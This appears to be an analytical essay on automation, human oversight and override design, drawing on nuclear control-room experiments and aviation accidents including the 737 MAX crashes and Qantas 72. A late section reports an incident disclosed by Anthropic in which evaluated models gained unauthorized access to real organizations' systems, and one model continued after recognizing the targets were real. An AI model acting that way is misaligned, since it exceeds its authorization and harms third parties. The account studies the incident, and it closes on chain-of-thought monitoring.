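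A 1998 study raised doubts about whether scenarios can be ranked by degree of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting how often the controllers, interlocks and other automatic devices had acted, how long they had been active, and how often operators had taken over from them manually. They could produce almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. In a real plant, the amount of automation and the work to be done change together, so it is hard to call one scenario "more automated" than another.

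The remaining two studies, both from 2002, tested computers that helped operators carry out written procedures. In the first, at a simulator owned by the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. The participants worked alone, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators, although the slides' summary lists them as licensed.

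The second study challenges the lumberjack effect most directly. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed crews worked through realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. Workload and performance during failures did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts. Awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, though this result was only just statistically significant.

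Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The experiment differed from most of the earlier ones in several ways:

| | Typical earlier experiment | 2002 reactor experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students | Licensed crews |
| Task | Simplified, learned for the experiment | Plant procedures in a full-scope simulator |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
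| Routine performance | Measured | Not measured |

The third difference matters most because the valve failed to close while the computer running the procedures kept working. A computer that helps people deal with faults may well help more if it does more, but this result does not show what happens when the computer itself stops working or gives bad advice.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different plant variables were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, with operators feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. That result was statistically much stronger than the one for awareness.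 Ratings can be wrong, but researchers who collect them should not ignore them just because other measures showed no effect.

These objections are convincing about the 2002 experiment, but they do not show that the lumberjack effect occurs in control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues themselves call an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning think that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so adding up results from simple tasks will not predict what a plant's crew does. Licensed operators have years of training, colleagues who check their work, and procedures for many failures. Any of these could make up for what automation takes away, but they could also fail together in an event that nobody had prepared for.

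Another nuclear experiment fits the lumberjack effect better. Tao (2021) tested emergency procedures with different degrees of automation and found that a high degree improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload but also reduced their awareness. Both experiments were nuclear, so the type of system cannot by itself explain why Tao's result differs from Jamieson and Skraaning's.

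Neither side has paid much attention to cases where automation works exactly as its designers intended but one of their assumptions is false, although this happens in many accidents. The A330's stall warning and the A320's braking interlock are both examples. Experiments differ from these cases when the automation breaks down completely, which at least signals operators to take over, or when a valve fails while the automation keeps working properly, which leaves operators with a reliable assistant. The flight-planning study comes closest to the accidents, because its tool followed its rules correctly and produced a dangerous route.

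### Drivers who supervise a car

Partly automated cars make ordinary drivers supervisors. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. They have much less training than a reactor crew, and usually no colleague to check on them.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, carried out a meta-analysis of studies of drivers using partial automation because earlier findings disagreed. Some studies had found that partial automation worsened mental workload, while others had found it similar to manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

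These measures bear on Bainbridge's point about monitoring, because a driver who looks away is less likely to notice that the car has misread the road. But how often drivers look away in ordinary traffic is not a measure of how well they handle a situation the car's designers did not anticipate, since a driver may watch the road and still expect the car to brake.

### Tests of ecological displays

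Ecological displays, which show the constraints that govern a process, should help operators find faults that designers did not anticipate. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente tested this in the 1990s with DURESS, a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. Six people operated it nearly every weekday for six months. Three used an ecological display, and three used one that showed only the components and their settings.

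On average, both groups completed routine tasks in about the same time, but the group with the conventional display was less consistent. Even after months of practice, they occasionally took about twice as long as usual. The group with the ecological display also diagnosed faults more accurately. With only three people in each group, one unusually good or bad operator could account for much of these differences, though after six months of practice, unfamiliarity with the displays is unlikely to explain them.

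The researchers also tested what the participants had learned about the plant. Those who thought about what the ecological display showed them developed a good understanding of how the plant worked. Others learned to respond to the shapes on the screen but understood little of what the shapes represented. Bainbridge had wondered in 1983 whether a display that is very easy to read might leave people with less knowledge to use when it is missing or wrong, because people remember information better if they have had to work out its meaning.

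*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) reports the most realistic test, which took place at Halden. Licensed operators used a full-scope simulator of a boiling-water reactor, and the study compared ecological displays with traditional ones and with a more modern set that did not follow the ecological method. The operators had procedures for some scenarios but not for those beyond the plant's design basis.

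On two independent measures, the ecological displays improved situation awareness in the scenarios without procedures, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem. In the other conditions, the displays had no general benefit, and operators using them sometimes scored worse on one of the measures.

This pattern is encouraging for Vicente and Rasmussen's method, because the benefit appeared in the kind of event it is meant for. Operators also had far more experience with traditional displays, which should have worked against the ecological ones. But an operator who becomes aware of a problem sooner still has to devise a response, and the advantage was weaker after the detection phase. The results also suggest that plants would need to combine these displays carefully with their procedures, since crews use procedures for most of the events they train for.

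### Tests of transparent automation

Operators may also cope better if the automation shows them what it is doing, an idea called automation transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson examined it in a series of experiments, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), and found benefits for automation of individual components, such as the controller that keeps a tank's level steady or the interlock that stops a pump. Operators can easily miss what such a device is doing, as the leaking tank showed, and Skraaning and Jamieson think transparency could be a powerful way to compensate for its hidden influence.

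Their third experiment did not replicate the benefit. In that experiment, the automation took control and carried out the steps of a procedure, much as a human colleague might. The researchers advise designers not to assume that transparency helps with this kind of automation.

One possible reason is that operators need to know different things about the two kinds of automation. To understand a level controller, an operator needs to know its target and how far its valve is open. Understanding a computer that is working through a procedure requires knowing which step it has reached, why it chose that procedure and what it will do if a step fails. Showing all of this gives the operator more to read, and he may still be unable to judge whether the computer chose the right procedure, which is Bainbridge's problem of checking a computer's decisions.

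If this explanation is correct, transparency will be most useful against masking, where a single comparison can reveal the fault, and less useful for supervising automation that plans. The experiments do not establish the reason for the difference, and presenting the computer's plan differently might have worked better.

### Practising for events nobody has described

Training is the most obvious remedy for skills that fade. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift or, if that is impractical, having them practice on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately.

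Simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. They are also unreliable for faults that engineers have predicted but never seen, because the engineers may not know how the plant would behave. Teaching people to recognize known faults does not prepare them for others. Bainbridge therefore recommends training in general strategies, using simulations of rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not.

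She also notes that operators at plants with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at solving problems on the job. Operators get the least practice where the automation works best. A company with very reliable automation may therefore need to spend the most on training, even though its good record makes training look least necessary.

### What would settle the matter

All these experiments are limited by the fact that the researcher planned the failure. A stuck valve may surprise the crew, but the researcher chose the valve, knows the right response and has decided how to score it. People in a simulator study also expect something to go wrong, so they are probably more alert than a crew in the middle of a quiet night shift. And a simulator can only behave in ways its designers modelled, so a crew that tries something original may get an unrealistic result.

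Researchers cannot remove this difficulty entirely, but they can hide the test from the people who design the automation and displays. They could freeze a design and then test it with events that later occur in real plants, which would be new to the designers, though not to the researchers. This would test ecological displays much better than using a fault chosen by someone who knows what the display shows.

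The experiments should also test each degree of automation separately in at least three situations: the automation stops, a plant component fails while the automation works properly, and the automation keeps working on a false assumption. Researchers should measure the same crews' routine performance, and ask them about current plant conditions as well as which variables matter. If both sides of the lumberjack dispute agreed on the measures beforehand, neither could easily dismiss the result.

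Recruiting enough crews is a harder problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of crews with little automation can handle a certain surprise, compared with 60 per cent of crews with a lot. That would be a serious difference in safety, but an experiment with eight crews in each group would have only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. An 80 per cent chance would require nearly 40 crews in each group, which means recruiting from many plants.

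Researchers usually get more information from a few crews by testing each one several times under different conditions. This works for routine tasks but works badly for surprises, because the first failure matters most and a crew that has seen one will watch the automation more closely from then on.

Records from real operations could fill part of this gap. Airlines already collect flight data, so researchers could examine every unexpected autopilot disconnection, including the many that ended safely, and compare how crews coped in aircraft with different degrees of automation. These events would be unplanned, although researchers could not assign crews to aircraft at random, and the aircraft would also differ in other ways.

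## Whether operators should be able to override the automation

Designers have to decide how much authority to give operators before better experiments are available. Any machine that can act against an operator's wishes needs a rule for whose command takes effect when they conflict. The best rule depends on whether the operator or the automation is more likely to be right when the automation's model doesn't match the world, and on how quickly anyone can tell.

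### Kinds of override

| Kind | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | An Airbus A330 in normal mode holds the angle of attack below the stall | Nothing, short of disabling equipment that the limit depends on |
| Limit that yields to force | Beyond about 35° of bank, the control wheel of a Boeing 777 pushes back | Hold the wheel against the push |
| Full disconnection | A button switches off the autopilot | Remove the whole function, including the parts that still work |

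Degani and colleagues describe some envelope protection devices as taking control in a way the operator cannot override. Crews have occasionally found a way round a hard limit. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze after take-off from Bilbao, and the computers rejected the third sensor's readings because they disagreed with the other two. The computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots could stop the descent by holding the stick back, but the computers kept trying to lower the nose until the crew switched off some of the air data equipment, which put the computers into a mode without that protection.

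Each kind of override requires something different from the operator. A limit that pilots can override by pulling harder works well if they do so only with good reason. Disconnecting the automation works well if pilots know which function is misbehaving, where its switch is and what else the switch turns off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the engines would affect how the aircraft handled when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), partly so that pilots of the previous model would not need simulator training. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring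 the nose down.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A single false reading could therefore set it off.

Pilots had two ways to stop MCAS. They could press the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the angle of attack still seemed too high. Or they could use a pair of cutout switches that removed power from the stabilizer's motor. On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back also stopped any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

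Boeing expected crews to notice an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, begin to respond within about three seconds and trim the aircraft back to normal. If the movement continued, they could follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which pilots learned by heart. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would correct each one fully. They tested a movement of 0.6 degrees in the simulator, although MCAS could command 2.5 degrees at low speed. They did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have set off other alarms.

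Crews knew nothing about MCAS, because neither the flight manuals nor the training mentioned it. Boeing had also specified an alert for a disagreement between the two angle sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which the Indonesian airline Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

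On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening, then used the cutout switches and continued to Jakarta.

A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. The captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times in about five minutes, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. He then gave control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed much less and instead pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. About a minute after the handover, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

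World of Aviation (2019) reprints the contributing factors that Indonesia's investigators identified, including the single sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS, the missing alert and the miscalibrated sensor. The investigators also criticized the airline. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, summarizes their findings as a mix of design and certification shortcomings, maintenance issues and pilot errors.

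After the accident, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin that pointed them to the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the crew used the switches. By then the stabilizer had moved a long way, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn it back with the hand wheel. The electric motor might have moved it, but the switches that stopped MCAS had also cut power to the motor. When that power later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

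On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two cutout switches stopped only the automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch stopped both the automatic and the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew needed an override that stopped only MCAS, which is what Woods and his colleagues meant by directable automation.

### Qantas 72

MCAS acted on its only source of data, but Qantas 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, had three, two of which worked properly throughout. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes what went wrong.

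Three units supplied the flight control computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other data. One of them began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor sometimes put the wrong label on a value, so that an altitude could be sent as an angle.

The computers normally used the average of the first two angle readings and compared both with the third. If one of the two suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with almost all spikes. But if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers went back to live readings, it could enter the average. With a true angle of 2 degrees and a spike of 50, for example, the average would be 26 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the wing stalls.

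The computers responded by pitching the aircraft down. The captain pulled back at once, but for about two seconds his stick had no effect. Most people who were not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less violently.

The captain had disconnected the autopilot before the first dive, but envelope protection remained in place because it is part of the flight controls.

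A switch to turn off the protection would probably not have prevented the injuries in the first dive, because the false command lasted less than two seconds. It might have prevented the second dive if the crew had known to use it. For two minutes before the first dive, they had known that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were unreliable, and he was flying by the other instruments. In that respect, their assessment of the situation was better than the computers'. But none of the many messages on their screen indicated a problem with the flight controls. Half an hour after the trouble began, the airline's engineers in Sydney could say only that the faulty unit seemed to be common to the fault messages.

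Three seconds after the second dive began, the computers switched, as designed, to a degraded mode that does not include the protection, so it stopped acting on the false angles.

The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had changed an aircraft's path, and Airbus has since redesigned the calculation. That is a low rate of harm for a hard limit. But nobody has counted how many stalls the limit prevented over the same hours, which we would also need to know to judge whether it was worth having.

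### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. The crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

The NTSB found that envelope protection had both helped and limited the captain. He flew the final approach more slowly than he intended, close to a stall. Because the computers prevented the wings from stalling, he could pull the stick fully back just before touchdown without risking a sudden drop.

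But as the aircraft neared its maximum angle, the same software reduced the effect of his last pull, so the nose did not rise as far as the limit would have allowed. The aircraft hit the water descending at about 12.5 feet a second, more than three times the rate assumed in its certification for landing on water, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. The NTSB blamed the hard landing mainly on the low airspeed.

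The protection probably helped the captain more than it hurt him. A little more lift might have softened the impact, but to use it safely he would have had to find the edge of the stall by feel, in a few seconds, on an aircraft with almost no thrust.

The hard limit was useful on this flight partly because the captain was free to depart from the written procedure. The checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at high altitude with plenty of time, and the crew got through only about a third of it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the checklist called for it. The NTSB credited this with keeping the flight controls in their normal mode, which kept the limit in place.

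### United 232

United 232, a DC-10, lost all its hydraulic systems over Iowa on 19 July 1989. The crew had no automation that could help. They also had no procedure to follow, because the manufacturer had considered such a failure too unlikely to need one.

The pilots steered by giving one wing engine more thrust than the other, but thrust also affected pitch. The aircraft rose and sank in long, slow waves, which the crew tried to damp by adding power as the nose fell and reducing it as the nose rose. Dennis Fitch, a United training captain travelling as a passenger, came forward and worked the throttles for most of the 44-minute flight that remained. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

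The pilots could make the thrust as uneven as they wanted. A designer might limit uneven thrust, since too much of it normally makes an aircraft harder to control. On this flight, uneven thrust was the only means of steering, and a hard limit would have blocked it.

The improvised method was unlikely to produce a safe landing. Pilots who later tried it in a simulator could not reliably reach a runway at a suitable speed, and the NTSB concluded that training crews to use it would be impractical. NASA engineers then wrote software that controlled an aircraft by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10. People had to discover that thrust could replace the control surfaces, but a computer could then control the thrust more precisely. An operator who overrides the automation may therefore only need to give it a different means of reaching the goal, rather than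 do everything by hand.

### When the override did the harm

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode emergency cooling that would have saved the core. The crash of Colgan Air 3407 was a more direct test of limits that an operator can override by force. On 12 February 2009, the crew of the Bombardier Q400 let its airspeed fall too low while approaching Buffalo, New York. A stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back, and the aircraft stalled. A second device, the stick pusher, then pushed the column forward three times, and each time he pulled against it. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

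An A320 in its normal mode would have limited the angle of attack no matter how hard the captain pulled. The Q400's designers let pilots overpower the stick pusher because a false reading could otherwise force the nose down near the ground.

In both the Colgan and Lion Air accidents, the column was shaking, the automation was pushing the nose down and a pilot was pulling against it. The Lion Air pilots were right to resist, but the Colgan captain was not. The force of the pull could not distinguish the two cases, because frightened pilots pull hard whether or not they understand the problem. Airspeed was a much better clue, since the Colgan aircraft was slow and getting slower, while both airspeed indicators on the Lion Air aircraft showed a speed well above the stall for most of the flight.

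The crew of Air France 447 had no automatic limit to override, because the computers had already dropped the stall protection. Giving operators full authority when the automation's data become unreliable helps only if they can fly safely without the automation, using instruments that may also be failing.

### What accident files leave out

These cases show that overrides can save or destroy an aircraft, but not how often each happens. Investigators mostly study accidents. When an operator corrects the automation, or a limit stops an operator's mistake, the flight usually ends normally and no one investigates it.

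Suppose pilots override a function 1,000 times in one year. They are right 900 times, and five of the 100 wrong overrides end in accidents. The accident files then contain only those five harmful overrides, although 900 of the 1,000 were correct. The files are skewed against hard limits in the same way, because a limit that prevents 50 stalls and causes one accident appears in them only for the accident.

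The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018 would probably have remained unknown if the aircraft had not crashed the next day. The crew successfully overrode the automation with the cutout switches, and the next crew needed to know how. The first crew reported a warning light and disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings, but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches. The airline's duty manager saw nothing urgent in the report, and the engineers in Jakarta worked on the wrong parts.

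The flight data recorder had captured all of it, so recordings are a better source than written reports. To estimate how often overrides help, airlines would need to collect every case in which the automation enforced a limit, a pilot pushed against a limit, or a crew disconnected part of the automation, whether or not anything went wrong. Reviewers could then judge whether the crew's action or the automation's was right, ideally without knowing how the flight ended. Where the answer is unclear, engineers could replay the flight in a simulator with the opposite decision.

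Waymo has done something similar with cars. In 2020 it published results from 6.1 million miles of automated driving with safety drivers in Arizona. When a driver had taken over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29 that the drivers had apparently prevented. The count of 29 depends on Waymo's simulator and its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

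### A rule for disagreements

Designers could use such data to decide whether to allow an override. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, they should allow it when the operator is more likely than the automation to be right in the cases where the two disagree. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it mostly reflects cases where they agree, in which an override would change nothing.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft's automation lowers the nose when it calculates that a stall is close. On 10,000 occasions, the pilot and the automation each judge whether the nose should go down:

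| | Automation right | Automation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot right** | 9,892 | 8 |
| **Pilot wrong** | 98 | 2 |

Although the pilot is right 99 per cent of the time, he is right on only eight of the 106 occasions when he and the automation disagree, or about 7.5 per cent. If their errors are equally serious, the automation should prevail when they disagree.

They may not cost the same. Let *p* be the chance that the operator is right when the two disagree, *B* the cost of blocking an operator who is right, and *H* the cost of obeying one who is wrong. Allowing the override is better if

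*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* and *H* are equal, *p* has to exceed one half. Suppose that blocking a correct override usually causes a crash, while most wrong overrides do little harm because the pilot has time to correct them, so that *B* is 20 times *H*. The threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The pilot's 7.5 per cent chance of being right exceeds this, so the designer should allow the override even though it will usually be a mistake. If *B* is only ten times *H*, the threshold is about 9.1 per cent and the designer should have the automation block the override.

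Woods separates two factors that affect these odds: a person's ability to tell right machine outputs from wrong ones, called sensitivity, and the amount of evidence the person requires before rejecting an output. Making a limit harder to push through mainly raises the amount of evidence pilots require. They will override less often, but the overrides they still make may be no better. A display that shows whether the sensors agree can improve sensitivity.

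The automation can use the same evidence to decide when to yield. Suppose the aircraft in the example compares its angle sensors and finds a discrepancy in ten of the 106 disagreements, including seven of the eight in which the pilot is right. The designer can then allow overrides only in those ten cases. The pilot makes three wrong overrides, and the automation blocks one correct one:

| Policy | Total cost if *B* = *H* = 1 | Total cost if *B* = 20 and *H* = 1 |
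|---|---|---|
| Never allow an override | 8 | 160 |
| Always allow it | 98 | 98 |
| Allow it only when the sensors disagree | 4 | 23 |

The third policy is best under both weightings of the two errors, but not under every weighting. If obeying a wrong pilot were five times as bad as blocking a right one, the pilot would have to be right at least 83 per cent of the time to justify an override, and even in the ten cases the rate is only 70 per cent. The figures also assume that the pilot performs as well with faulty sensors as with working ones, which Air France 447 gives reason to doubt. Comparing sensors would also miss a fault that affected them all in the same way.

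The rule also doesn't account for how long operators need to recognize a mistake. The Lion Air crew that landed safely needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to become more likely than the automation to be right about the stabilizer. On Qantas 72, the harm occurred in less than two seconds. If automation can do serious damage before anyone understands its mistake, an override comes too late, so designers should also restrict how much the automation can do on its own. Boeing did this when it revised MCAS after the two accidents. The new version compares both angle sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle is too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

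## Whether learning systems widen the design envelope

Boeing's engineers could restrict MCAS after the two crashes because they had written its rules and could find the ones that failed. Engineers build a learning system by collecting examples, choosing a measure of success and having a computer adjust millions or billions of numbers until the system does well on the examples, instead of writing most of its rules themselves. Nobody lists every state the system should handle, so its design envelope is whatever range of conditions it turns out to work in, and engineers have to estimate the edge by testing. Such a system may cope with events that no designer thought of, but the edge of its envelope may be harder to see than that of the automation it replaces.

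### Rules that nobody wrote

The designer of a conventional leak alarm for the tank writes a rule, such as sounding when inflow exceeds outflow by 1 litre a second. To train an alarm instead, the designer collects past readings that someone has labelled "leak" or "no leak". A computer then looks for the parameters *θ* that make the average error as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ)

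Here *x*ᵢ is one set of readings, *y*ᵢ is the right label, *f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*) is the system's answer and *L* is the penalty for a wrong one. The formula covers only the *n* recorded cases. A low average error is good evidence that the system will do well on new cases of the same kind, but weak evidence about any others.

If every leak in the training records happened in winter, an alarm that uses cold weather as a stand-in for a leak will do well on those records but miss a leak in July. The valve light at Three Mile Island was also a stand-in, but engineers had chosen it and could explain what it measured, whereas the trained alarm's stand-in came from the training process and isn't documented in any manual.

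Designers of large language models express their intentions in written instructions as well as in the data and the training objective. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text to continue a passage, then train it further to follow instructions. The company that deploys the model writes a page or two of instructions, in ordinary prose, for the particular job. The company may also connect the model to other software so that it can carry out a task in steps, which makes the model an "agent".

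*The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) divides a specified system into modes, each with its own objectives, data and thresholds for handing over to another mode. A display can then show which mode is active, whether it still suits the conditions and which mode is likely to come next. A learned system may have no separate modes to show. Engineers can put a learned system inside a specified mode and set limits around it, but they have to write those limits in the usual way.

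Most learning systems have stopped learning by the time they enter service, so engineers can test a fixed version. If a system passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary operation, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate there is below 3 in 1,000. But if one kind of event makes up only one case in 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that the tests include no example of it, so a system that always fails on that event would probably still get a perfect score.

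### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers would like the system to report when it meets something unlike its training data. The simplest method uses the system's own confidence. Suppose the trained leak alarm calculates the probability of a leak as 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* = 4(*d* − 0.5) and *d* is inflow minus outflow in litres a second:

| Difference *d* (L/s) | Calculated chance of a leak |
|---|---|
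| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 30 | Practically 100% |

A difference of 30 is more than twice what the inflow valve can supply, so a meter must be broken. Yet the alarm reports a leak with its highest confidence yet, because its confidence measures how far the reading is from the boundary between the two labels, not how closely it resembles past readings. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common class of neural networks has the same weakness in almost every direction away from its training data.

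Other methods fail in other ways. Engineers can train several systems separately and treat disagreement as a warning, but systems trained on the same records may make the same mistake, much as two iced-up probes can outvote a good one. Engineers can also train a model to estimate how probable an input is. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained such a model on photographs of animals and vehicles, and it rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those in its training data.

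Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995. Fewer than 2 per cent of its warnings are real, so operators would soon learn to ignore them.

Language models make the problem harder to define. Almost every long request is new as a sequence of words, so novelty alone is weak evidence that a request falls outside the design envelope. The dangerous requests may look ordinary but rest on an assumption about the world that is no longer true.

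### The case for a wider envelope

General models can handle tasks that nobody trained them for. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), a paper written for the fortieth anniversary of Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", describes this ability as a potential strength in unforeseen situations. It suggests that having people and machines share tasks, and pass them back and forth as circumstances change, will work better than having people monitor machines and step in when something goes wrong.

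In Ashby's terms, such a model has more variety because it can combine pumps, valves and calculations into a plan that no designer stored, although it can use only the equipment that is installed.

People can also redirect a language model in ordinary words, whereas older directable controllers accept only the commands their designers provided. An operator could in principle ask for the kind of correction that the crew of Air France 447 had no switch for, even if nobody had foreseen the need.

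Electricity grid operators have begun to use language models for slower work, although nobody flies an airliner with one. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot project at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. The tool only advises staff, who can ask it which maintenance requests might limit a particular transmission path the next day. Its answers refer them to past requests and operating procedures.

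Several projects have the model call established engineering software instead of doing the calculations itself. Argonne National Laboratory built a grid assistant called GridMind this way. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) applies the approach to studies at RTE, the French grid operator, through a common protocol that lets a language model use older programs without a full rebuild. An engineer might ask whether the network could withstand a certain outage, or which of two remedies would work better. In 1987, Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted to give operators the designers' analytical tools, and these assistants come closer to that than most control rooms have since. At RTE, however, they support planning studies, where there is more time to correct a wrong answer than in live control.

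### Uneven competence

A wider range of competence can still have gaps. He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) studied a software company whose programmers adopted AI coding tools. In code collections started since 2022, adoption raised a programmer's output by about 44 per cent. In older ones, the estimate was 12 per cent, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Either way, a manager who knew only the average effect would have expected too much of the tools in old code.

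Grid specialists report other gaps. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) summarizes a warning from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that language models invent data categories and may ignore instructions. Operators most need help in extreme cases, but *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists those missing from the training data among the hurdles for a tool that Choi's team is developing to interpret grid alarms.

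Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, add that a model may answer the same question differently each time. The formal display test of Degani and colleagues applies only to deterministic machines, so it can't be used on such a model. Ordinary testing also becomes slower, because each question has to be repeated. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and would need to ask 29 times to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

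A learning system may also keep following an instruction after conditions have changed. Suppose an operator tells the tank's assistant to ignore low-level alarms while a crew cleans the tank. The crew leaves early, the tank refills, and an hour later it starts leaking. A colleague would probably understand that the instruction no longer applied. The assistant might or might not, and its designers cannot look up a rule to find out how it will treat the alarm.

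*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) proposes a safeguard for commands in control rooms. The assistant states how it has interpreted a request, highlights the intended action on the screen and waits for confirmation. This should catch many misunderstandings of the request, but it would not help with the cleaning instruction, which both sides understood correctly when the operator gave it.

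### A false assumption in the instructions

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a case in which its models' instructions did not match their real environment. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic was testing the models' security skills in what it believed were sealed simulations. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection live. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations, which they mostly treated as part of the exercise.

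The statement about internet access served the same role as the A330's assumption that a very slow aircraft is on the ground. But the A330's computer had no way to check its assumption, while the models encountered evidence against theirs, and three models responded differently. One identified the systems as real in its written reasoning and continued. Another considered this possibility but dismissed it, partly because it took the computers' date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged, although the date was correct. The third, a newer research model, stopped once the evidence showed that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

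A learned system can therefore sometimes detect a false assumption in its instructions. Six runs are too few to show how often, and Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also made the models it was reporting on, and was still discussing an outside review when it published the account.

The designers did no better at detecting the mismatch. The earliest incidents were in April, but neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the live connection until July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted a search. Anthropic thinks that stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents, but that addresses only this assumption. For others, designers would need to check the statements in a model's instructions against the actual equipment before each run, as Rasmussen wanted plant owners to check the assumptions of a risk analysis.

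### Reading a model's reasoning

Anthropic could tell how the three models had interpreted the evidence because the models wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and monitoring it is one of the main ways they find out why a model acted as it did.

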